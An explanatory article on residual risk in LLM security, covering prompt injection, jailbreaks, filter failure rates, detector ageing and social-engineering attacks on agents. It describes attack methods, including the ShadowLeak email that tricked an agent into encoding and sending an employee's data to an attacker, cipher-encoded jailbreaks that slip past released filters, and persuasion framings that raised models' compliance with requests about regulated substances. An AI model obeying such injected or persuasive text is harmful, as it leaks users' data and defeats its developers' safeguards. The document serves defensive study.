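# Residual risk in LLM security: new prompt attacks, social engineering and adaptive attackers

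## What is residual risk in an LLM system?

Residual risk in a large language model (LLM) system is the expected harm that remains after all the chosen defences are in place. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build LLMs into customer-service chat, email, recruitment software and programming tools. Many of these products are agents, meaning the LLM acts through tools such as an email account, a browser or a code interpreter. Anyone who can get text into such a system can try to misuse it, whether to obtain something its developer forbids, to extract private data or to make it act against its owner. Developers add defences against this misuse both inside the model and around it.

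The term *residual risk* is older than LLMs. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives three definitions, taken from different documents. One is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied", and another is nearly the same but refers to "controls/countermeasures". The third is broader and covers whatever risk remains after an organisation has documented and carried out its "risk responses", which in ordinary risk management can include buying insurance or giving up the activity.

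### Putting a number on it

A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

R = N × p × L

Residual risk can be written as R = N × p × L, where R is the expected loss per year, N is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt causes harm with the defences switched on, and L is the average loss when it does. Suppose a company's email assistant faces 50,000 attempts a year and its defences stop 99.9% of them. The other 0.1% is 50 successful attempts, so at an average loss of £2,000 each, the company still expects to lose £100,000 a year.

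R is an average, so fifty losses of £2,000 give the same R as one loss of £100,000. An owner therefore also needs some idea of the worst case.

Of the three quantities, p is the hardest to estimate. Logs give a rough figure for N, at least for attempts that somebody recognises, and an owner can start to estimate L by listing what the system can reach. Estimates of p come from tests, and testers can only include attacks they know about or can invent. NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, that new attacks can change the result, and that testing may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

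A few unfamiliar attacks can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 attempts were of a kind that no defender had seen, and half of those worked (the figures are invented). The 49,500 familiar attempts would produce about 50 successes and the 500 unfamiliar ones would produce 250. The expected loss would rise from £100,000 to about £600,000, although a test on familiar attacks would still show a 0.1% success rate.

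If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on p is still about 0.3%. Over 50,000 attempts, that rate would mean 150 successes and £300,000 in losses. The limit holds only if real attempts resemble the ones in the test.

Three kinds of attack make this assumption less reliable. A zero-day prompt attack is of a kind that defenders did not know about when it was first used. Social engineering relies on false context, authority, urgency or trust, and need not contain an explicit command. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how a particular defence behaves, whereas a static attack is a fixed text written without reference to the defence. Published results usually give an attack success rate, which may be either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Only a rate per attempt can be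 used as p in the formula above.

### One sequence of tokens

Much of the difficulty with p comes from the way an LLM takes in text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from NIST, a developer uses the system prompt, which holds the application's standing instructions, to instruct the model to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. A user asks for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020, and the application fetches two documents about ACME's results and adds them to the input. The model receives the system prompt, the question and the documents as one sequence of tokens. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the answer is complete.

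Developers use role tags to separate system instructions, user messages, the model's own output and tool results, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Each role has a degree of privilege. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should use a retrieved web page as information without following any instructions in it. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and how strongly they affect the model's behavior depends on what it learned in training.

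Ye and colleagues examined whether models keep track of the tags. They trained classifiers on models' internal states, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When text carried one tag but imitated the style of another role, the internal states matched the imitated role. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This last result is a correlation, but it fits the researchers' preferred explanation that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which an attacker can control even though the developer sets the tags.

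How far a test result carries over to new attacks also depends on why the model resisted. A model that ignored a command because it came from a web page would ignore it in any wording, but if the model refused because the command resembled attacks from its training, it may well follow one that looks different. Ye and colleagues think that current defences rely mostly on recognising such resemblances.

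### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer forbids. For example, the developer of a children's reading app might forbid swearing. If a parent asks the app for dialogue from an ill-tempered pirate and gets a mild swear word, that is a jailbreak, because the user wanted the output and it broke the developer's rule.

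Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that have no authority over it. The injection is direct if the user types it. For example, a shop's chatbot has a system prompt that limits it to questions about orders, but a customer sends a message that claims to replace this rule, and the chatbot writes a poem about a cat. Direct injections overlap a good deal with jailbreaks, which defeat limits on content, and a single message can be both. NIST classes both as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user.

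In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the application. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and needs to control only one document that it will process. NIST notes that in many such attacks the main user is the one harmed.

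Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for instructions from a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and compares them to phishing emails. The cat poem would not count under that definition, so figures for prompt injection from different organisations may measure different things.

In the recruiter's case, the damage is an undeserved interview. If the same software could also send email and open personnel files, a hidden line in a CV could cause it to leak other people's data. The attack might be no more likely to succeed, but the loss would be far greater, which is why agents have made an old weakness more pressing.

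### The NCSC's argument about SQL injection

David C is technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, the part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security. His post challenges an analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection that many security engineers find natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or alter the database, because the database treats the input as an instruction. NIST describes the mixing of data and instructions in LLMs as a similar flaw. David C accepts that resemblance but disputes the inference that a similar cure must exist.

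Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends that text to the database separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats the text only as a value to store or look up. This works because a database handles instructions and data differently. But inside an LLM, David C argues, "there is only ever 'next token'". Every part of the sequence feeds the same prediction, so developers have no placeholder that would keep untrusted text from acting as an instruction. He concludes that they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that some risk will remain.

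He hedges this ("very possible", "a good chance"), and rightly, because the argument is based on how current LLMs work and does not prove that nobody could design a model with separate channels. Estimating residual risk requires only the narrower claim that, with current models, a defender can reduce p, perhaps by a lot, but cannot make it zero by construction the way a parameterised query does for the text it covers.

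Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL and few had dealt with the problem. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies embed generative AI in most of their applications, this time with no complete fix available.

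Instead of the SQL analogy, David C proposes calling an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler check the user's permissions. The recruiter's LLM is in a comparable position because it has the recruiter's access while it reads the candidate's words. For the same fix to work, the LLM would have to establish reliably which party each instruction came from, and a single sequence of tokens does not guarantee that it can. The LLM is "inherently" confusable because the problem lies in the LLM itself. David C advises owners to reduce the likelihood and impact of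 attacks, and adds that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Four kinds of defence

Prompt wording sets untrusted text apart, for instance inside tags, and instructs the model to treat it as data. Training teaches the model to prioritise trusted instructions and to refuse attacks it recognises. Filters are rules or classifiers outside the main model that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. System-level controls are limits that ordinary software enforces around the model, such as permissions, spending caps or required user confirmation.

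Prompt wording, training and filters all reduce p, the probability that an attack succeeds. David C criticizes them for imposing a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not contain one, so each makes success less likely without ruling it out. Filters also wrongly flag some harmless items, and the share they flag is called the false positive rate. System-level controls mostly reduce L, the loss from a successful attack. For example, a spending cap limits how much a model can spend after it has followed a hidden instruction to spend money.

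Developers usually combine the four, and OpenAI lists training, monitoring, sandboxing and user confirmations among its layers. How much a combination helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If a filter misses one attack in 20, a model follows one in 50, and the two failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through both, the same 0.1% rate as in the email assistant example. If the filter misses every attack that the model follows, p is 2%, and the same 50,000 attempts produce 1,000 successes and a loss of £2 million. NIST cautions that detection systems may have correlated failures with the models they monitor, so developers should check that the failures are independent before multiplying the two rates.

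### How practitioners rank the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new list of the ten most serious risks for LLM applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranks first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency, up from sixth place, means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, linked the next stage of the work to agents in a September announcement by OWASP (2026). He said security teams should assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable limits on what it can access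 and do.

The incident data do not support prompt injection's first place in the ranking. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security vendor Invicti, a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and incident data, new in this edition, make up the other quarter. The data consist of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or programs act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

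OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the danger. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried yet, or if victims did not recognise what had happened to them. These explanations cannot be told apart from the count alone. A vulnerability database lists flaws that somebody found and reported, not how many attempts were made, what share of them worked or what they cost. It therefore supplies none of the three numbers in the formula, and the top ranking remains mostly a judgement by people who build and attack these systems.

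## Why do filters lag behind new attacks?

Many filters catch most of the attacks their developers tested but miss almost all attacks of a new kind, mainly because developers build filters from attacks they already know about. Owners also need to keep false alarms rare, which limits how strict a filter can be. Computer scientists have proved that, for some models, no fast filter outside the model can recognise every harmful input.

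### How rules and classifiers decide

The simplest filter is a keyword rule, usually a regular expression, a pattern that software searches for in text. A rule might flag any document in which "ignore" comes within five words of "instructions". It runs almost instantly, and anyone who reads it can see why it flagged something. If the recruiter from the previous section used it to screen CVs, it would miss a hidden line that tells the model to approve the application, because that line contains neither word. It would also flag a harmless letter asking staff to ignore last week's parking instructions.

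Munirathinam (2026) developed the open-source detector prompt-shield and, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested its rules on 8,276 attacks from three published collections that were not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly override the model's instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections without the usual override words. The low figure is easier to believe because developers have an interest in reporting high figures for their own tools.

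With a trained classifier, developers do not write the patterns themselves. They collect thousands of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. In one of the simplest designs, logistic regression on word counts, each word has a weight and the score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

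where x₁ is the number of times the first word occurs, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the filter flags a text whose score reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Suppose that b is −3 and that training has given "ignore" a weight of 2 and "instructions" a weight of 1.5 (the numbers are invented). A text with one of each scores 0.62, so the filter flags it. A text without these or any other weighted words scores 0.05 and passes.

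Most current classifiers are neural networks that take word order and context into account, so they recognise many paraphrases that a rule would miss. But they still score a text by how closely it resembles labelled examples. A low score means the text does not look like the attacks in the training set, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection would trigger it, then kept that threshold while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less, so the detectors had rated them as almost certainly harmless.

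All three detectors did badly on injections that change what the model does without adding anything harmful, such as a line in an email that makes the model answer in another language. To find out why, Biswas compared harmful and innocuous instructions, both on their own and inside documents. The detectors responded to harmful wording, but hardly at all to an instruction appearing where none belonged. Biswas also ran the injections on two small open models, and the detectors had missed most of the ones that worked.

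### Tests on unseen attacks

Filters have done much better in other tests. Researchers often leave one kind of attack out of the training set and then check whether the filter catches it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test of AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average and flagged none of the harmless prompts. But all four families have the same goal, so the held-out attacks may resemble the training examples more than a wholly new kind of attack would.

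*BASIS* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of the text. Each probe was trained on one of six standard kinds of injection and tested on the others. Every probe ranked the unfamiliar attacks above clean inputs, even the one trained only on the simplest kind. Perhaps the six kinds have a similar effect inside the model, but all of them are well-known and static.

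*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) introduces DeFuse, a detector for hidden instructions that take effect only when some condition is met. The test attacks shared no components, such as trigger words or payloads, with the training attacks. DeFuse caught 88.0% of them at a false positive rate of 4.7%, but these attacks were built in the same way as the ones used in training.

The failures involve bigger changes. One of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for sudden shifts in writing style, had a perfect score on Munirathinam's own artificial test set, then caught none of the 30 attacks in a new set of 50 business documents. Combined with the keyword rules and a third detector, it was part of a system that still caught 22 of the 30, which is a good reason to combine filters that fail in different ways. Shire and Kim (2026) tested injection detectors on their benchmark, *PIDS-Bench*, and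 found that one small neural classifier caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in programming code.

A filter can still catch a reworded attack when the attack's goal or construction stays the same. It tends to fail when the attack uses a type of text or content that the training set did not cover. Developers can't know in advance which kind of attack will come next, and an attacker who studies the filter can choose a kind it is likely to miss.

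### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a new attack works against a deployed system. It has three parts:

exposure window = time to discover + time to fix + time to roll out

Filters lag behind new attacks because defenders need time to recognise an attack after its first use, change the filter or the model, and deploy the change to every running copy.

*Before We Knew It*, a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, measured how long attacks on ordinary software go on before the flaw they exploit is publicly disclosed. Such attacks are called zero-day attacks. The researchers searched dated records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited flaws not yet disclosed at the time. They found 18 zero-day attacks, 11 of which the industry had not known about. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day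 Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*, the attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on the same flaws grew by up to 100,000 times.

The 312-day average only counts time up to disclosure, so it leaves out any delay before users installed a fix. It also covers only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so attacks that nobody noticed are missing from the data.

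A long window would be expensive for the email assistant in the previous section, which lost £500,000 a year to 250 successful attacks of an unfamiliar kind. That calculation assumed that the defenders never caught up. If the attempts come at an even rate and the defenders stop them after 312 days, about 214 still succeed and the loss is nearly £430,000. If the defenders need only 73 days, 50 succeed and the loss is £100,000.

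Defenders of LLM systems have some advantages over the software companies of 2012. They can retrain a small filter much faster than the main model, and operators of online services can update the filter without waiting for users to install anything. But attacks may be no easier to discover, since a successful prompt attack can look like any other text in a log. And while a software patch can remove a specific flaw, retraining a filter on examples of an attack only makes it more likely to catch similar ones.

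### How detectors age

Jailbreaks change as users find, share and modify them, so a filter that isn't updated gradually gets worse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline. Because providers keep users' conversations private, the researchers used public sources to reconstruct ten months of traffic, from February to December 2023. They collected about 900 dated jailbreaks from online communities and another 3,000 from a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked, favouring popular and fast-rising ones from the website. They then added 19,650 harmless requests from real chat logs.

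A classifier was trained on the first month of data and never retrained. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Regular retraining prevented almost all of this. Each week, the researchers used the current classifier to label the new traffic, then trained the next version on everything labelled so far. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged classifier caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining on correct human labels also gave 99.7%.

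Retraining a classifier on its own labels works only if it already recognises most incoming attacks. A slightly altered jailbreak still scores above the threshold, so it enters the training set as an attack and helps the next version recognise further alterations. But an entirely new kind of jailbreak scores low and enters the training set as harmless text, which could make the next version worse. The amount of labelled data used to train the first version also matters. When Piet and colleagues used one week of labelled data instead of a month, retraining on the classifier's own labels reduced detection slightly, from 98.0% to 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining on human labels raised it to 99.8%.

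The researchers also tested the retrained classifier on two kinds of attack that were missing from its training data, GCG and AutoDAN. Both use software to search for text that overcomes a model's refusals. The classifier caught 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN ones, even though neither kind was designed to evade it.

A second method, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It begins when a moderation tool labels one of the model's answers as harmful. Software cuts the harmful request out of the user's prompt and tries ten other harmful requests in its place. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the remaining text is probably a working jailbreak. The method tests what the text does, so unfamiliar wording matters less. Because it needs a harmful answer to start, it can shorten the discovery part of the exposure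 window but cannot prevent the first successful attack.

Apart from the two automated attacks, these figures come from 2023 jailbreaks that people wrote for a single message. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the classifier. Attacks on agents in 2026 may well change faster, in which case weekly retraining would recover less.

### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive filter would catch more new attacks, but it would also flag more harmless text, which vastly outnumbers attacks in most systems. Suppose a company scans a million documents, of which 10 are malicious, with a filter that catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 9 of the malicious documents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, staff need more than 300 hours to find the 9 attacks.

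A lower false positive rate would help, as long as the filter went on catching 9 of the 10:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Few published tests can confirm such low rates. AdvGuard flagged none of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts in each test, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in a million documents. DeFuse's false-alarm rate of 4.7% would mean 47,000 false alarms in the same number of documents.

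F1, the usual measure of a detector's quality, can hide the problem. It combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and a perfect detector scores 1. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, the filter in the example would raise 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.94. On the million documents, its F1 is about 0.002.

Some systems block flagged text automatically, which leaves staff with nothing to check but can deprive users of text they need. This can happen even when the alarm is correct. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a system that discards a 50-page financial report because of one injected sentence.

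Owners who want fewer false alarms usually raise the threshold. This removes the lowest-scoring alarms, which include harmless texts that look a little suspicious and attacks that look almost harmless. Manipulation by false context, for example, can read just like a business email. With only the threshold changed, Piet and colleagues' classifier caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, 96.9% at 0.3% and 95.8% at 0.1%. Cutting false alarms by nine-tenths therefore roughly doubled the number of missed attacks. Results varied by about two percentage points between training runs, but raising the threshold on the same classifier can never catch more attacks.

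The attacks that got past Biswas's three detectors scored close to zero, and so does most harmless text. Lowering the threshold again, far enough to catch these attacks, would also flag much of a company's ordinary traffic.

Shire and Kim looked for a threshold at which a detector would have a high F1 and flag few harmless prompts. They took harmless prompts about security from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of these, and a larger share of a second set that Shire and Kim had built from worst cases. They then trained three detectors of their own, each from five random starting points, and tried every threshold. None of the three reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the prompts from public collections. At its most favourable setting, each still flagged between 23% and 28% of them on average.

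Shire and Kim also added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had built in a similar way, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. The detectors had the same trouble with unfamiliar harmless text as other filters have with unfamiliar attacks. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so most companies would see a much lower rate of false alarms, though a security firm whose staff often discuss attacks might not.

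### What the theorems prove

More varied training data would reduce both kinds of error. Two groups of researchers have asked whether any filter could eliminate them.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) discuss the limits of what they call LLM censorship in the conference paper *Position*, starting with filters that judge programs, such as one meant to block all code that behaves like malware. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. A perfect malware filter is therefore impossible. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point out that malware detection is hard in practice too.

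Their second result covers texts of limited length. It concerns filters that judge the meaning of a model's output, and it relies on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the output, but the filter does not know which code is in use.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

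Suppose the filter allows some texts, such as a soup recipe, and forbids others, such as instructions for tax fraud. Some reversible code turns the tax-fraud instructions into the soup recipe. The filter can't determine whether the user has this code, so under the third assumption it must forbid the recipe. The same argument applies to every allowed text. The filter must therefore either allow every text or forbid every text.

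The argument is valid, but its third assumption makes the filter's task nearly impossible, because the filter has to account for every conceivable code. To exploit this fully, an attacker would need a code that turns one particular forbidden answer into a soup recipe, and would have to design it without having seen the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually have to rely on general-purpose codes such as ciphers. Text in a cipher rarely looks like a recipe, so a filter could block unreadable text, though this would cause more false alarms.

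In one attack that needs no code, a user asks for several pieces of a harmful program in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. If each piece is harmless by itself, a filter that checks one text at a time finds nothing to block.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study input filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and an attacker whose prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no such filter can tell these prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable time to solve.

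The standard time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. The creator picks a number r and two secret primes, and publishes r and the product of the primes, n. The solution is r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help. The creator can use the primes to take a shortcut.

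Let r = 2, t = 5 and n = 3 × 11 = 33. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The creator divides the exponent, 2^5 = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keeps the remainder, 12, and finds that 2^12 mod 33 is also 4. The shortcut saves little here, but the creator would still finish almost at once if t were in the billions.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among likely next words. The attacker has a model use this string instead, which produces an innocent-looking prompt. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the string from random bits, so it cannot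 tell the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm of an output is very hard to judge, as with a business plan whose consequences appear only years later.

These are worst-case theorems. The first shows that there is a model for which every fast filter fails, and Ball and colleagues designed that model to solve hidden puzzles and obey what it finds inside. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside body imposing a filter needs one that works for every model, and that weaknesses which looked artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a fair defence of the theorem's relevance, but it does not give a failure rate. In the formula for residual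 risk, p depends on the attacks people actually try and the models they try them on, and the theorem is consistent with a filter that stops 99.9% of those attacks or one that stops 10%.

A defender can also avoid the theorem's assumptions. The assumed gap in computing time between the filter and the main model is realistic, since filters have to decide quickly and with little compute, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) treats it as a cause of many jailbreaks. But an owner could pay for a filter as powerful as the main model, or use a probe that reads the model's internal activity, as in *BASIS*, and the theorem's result for input filters doesn't cover either defense.

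Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) added small experiments on existing filters to the conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two released filters, and 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% past ShieldGemma. When they first encoded the prompts with a simple letter-shift cipher, the figures rose to 88% and 92%. An encoded prompt does harm only if the model then decodes and answers it. The researchers tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, but report only two examples, too few to estimate a success rate.

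## Why does social engineering get past filters?

Social engineering gets past filters because a false message can have the same wording as a true one, and most filters can check only the wording. For example, an attacker can steal an employee's address by asking for it to be sent to a compliance system the attacker owns, in the same words the company would use for a routine request to its own system.

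According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective prompt injections in real use increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include commands for any AI agent that visited it. OpenAI gives no counts to support this trend and relies on its own experience, which covers only attacks that somebody noticed or reported.

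### The restructuring email

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. Its text matches an email in *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's disclosure of an attack on Deep Research. This ChatGPT feature spends up to half an hour searching websites and connected accounts, then writes a report. The attack requires the user to have connected a Gmail inbox containing a genuine message with an employee's name and address. The attacker sends that inbox an email about a company restructuring. When the user asks for research on the day's emails about a new-employee process, Deep Research reads both messages and sends the name and address to the attacker's server.

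The email has four main elements:

| Element | How it looks to a filter | Fact that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history: the sender follows up on documents that the recipient supposedly raised at a recent meeting | An ordinary follow-up | The recipient never raised them |
| Routine tasks: finish some job descriptions, check a budget, find an employee's details | A colleague's to-do list | The sender is not a colleague |
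| Claimed authorisation: the assistant may retrieve and process employee records | A statement of company policy | Nobody at the company gave this permission |
| Destination: submit the details to a "compliance" system | A web address with a plausible name | The address belongs to an outsider |

A filter that receives only the email has none of the facts in the last column. Some would be easy to supply, such as a list of the web addresses the company uses for staff records. Others, such as what somebody said at a meeting, may not be written down anywhere.

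This email imitated office correspondence, but parts of it were unlike what colleagues usually write. It addressed the recipient's AI assistant directly, repeated that the assistant was authorised, urged it to keep trying if the connection failed, and warned that the report would otherwise be deficient. A filter trained on similar emails might well catch it.

Radware's researchers arrived at this version by trial and error. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, even when they disguised it as the user's own request. They made progress by specifying which tool to use and asking for repeated attempts. Finally, they told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. They found it relatively easy to get the model to treat the task as legitimate, but harder to make the agent open a suspicious address with the data attached. The researchers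 believe the encoding helped because a lower layer of the system then received only a harmless-looking string. The attack combined a false story with a technical trick, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without controlled comparisons.

OpenAI reports that the email worked in 50% of tests, while Radware claims a 100% success rate for its final version. Neither company gives the number of attempts. Radware sent OpenAI an improved variant the day after its first report, so the two figures may refer to different versions. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report.

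### Why it resembles detecting a lie

OpenAI argues that filters on incoming text, sometimes called "AI firewalls", usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting these attacks has become as hard as detecting a lie, and the filters often lack the necessary context.

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty clearer:

odds of an attack after reading = odds before reading × (frequency of such wording in attacks ÷ its frequency in honest emails)

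Suppose one email in 100,000 is an attack (all figures here are invented). A command to ignore earlier instructions might be 50,000 times as common in attacks as in honest emails. The odds that an email containing it is an attack are then about 1 to 2, which is high enough to justify blocking the email. A request to submit an employee's details to a compliance system might be only 10 times as common in attacks, so the odds are still about 1 to 10,000. If an attacker copies an honest email and changes only the web address, the rest of the wording is as common in honest emails as in attacks, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

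A better classifier can estimate this ratio more accurately, but it cannot extract information that the wording does not contain. Facts from outside the email can add information. For instance, if the company has never used the web address before, an attack is more likely, however normal the email sounds.

OpenAI's argument applies fully only to a perfect imitation, and the restructuring email fell short of that. But existing detectors do seem to depend on finding a command. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents, which browse sites on a user's behalf. Of its 991 malicious texts, 390 were image captions and pieces of web pages that could influence an agent without giving it an explicit instruction. Some detectors did moderately or very well on attacks with explicit instructions but largely failed on attacks without them.

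The agent's own model often has more context than a filter, since it can read the rest of the inbox, but it may still fail to use that information. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 16 models as injection detectors and 15 of them as agents. Some models detected injections when prompted to look for them, yet followed the same injections during a task.

### Persuasion by a user

Several experiments have tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on models. Most of them study jailbreaks, in which the user tries to persuade the model.

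Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, expert endorsements and false promises. They trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using these techniques and tested it on 50 requests. If one technique failed, they tried the next in a new conversation, going through the list up to 10 times. At least 92% of the requests eventually succeeded on each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in a comparison limited to three passes through the list.

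Each request had up to 400 chances, so the 92% is not a rate per attempt and cannot be used as p in the formula for residual risk. Some defences of the time looked for gibberish, which is often present in automated attacks but absent from fluent persuasion. Zeng and colleagues tried five other detection methods, which only reduced the success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to between 80% and 88%. Rephrasing each prompt before giving it to the model worked better, but 60% of the requests still succeeded.

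*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasive prompts with similar prompts without the persuasion. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance with objectionable requests, such as insulting the user, from about 33% to 72%.

The researchers now call that study preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances and tested seven persuasion principles, each with a matched control prompt. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised full or partial compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance increased for all 21 pairings of a model with a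 principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

The size of the effect varied widely. Praising the model raised compliance from 19% to 26%, while appeals to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%. One such appeal used a short scene in which "your sister" asked the question instead of a stranger. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, reports that this change alone raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance.

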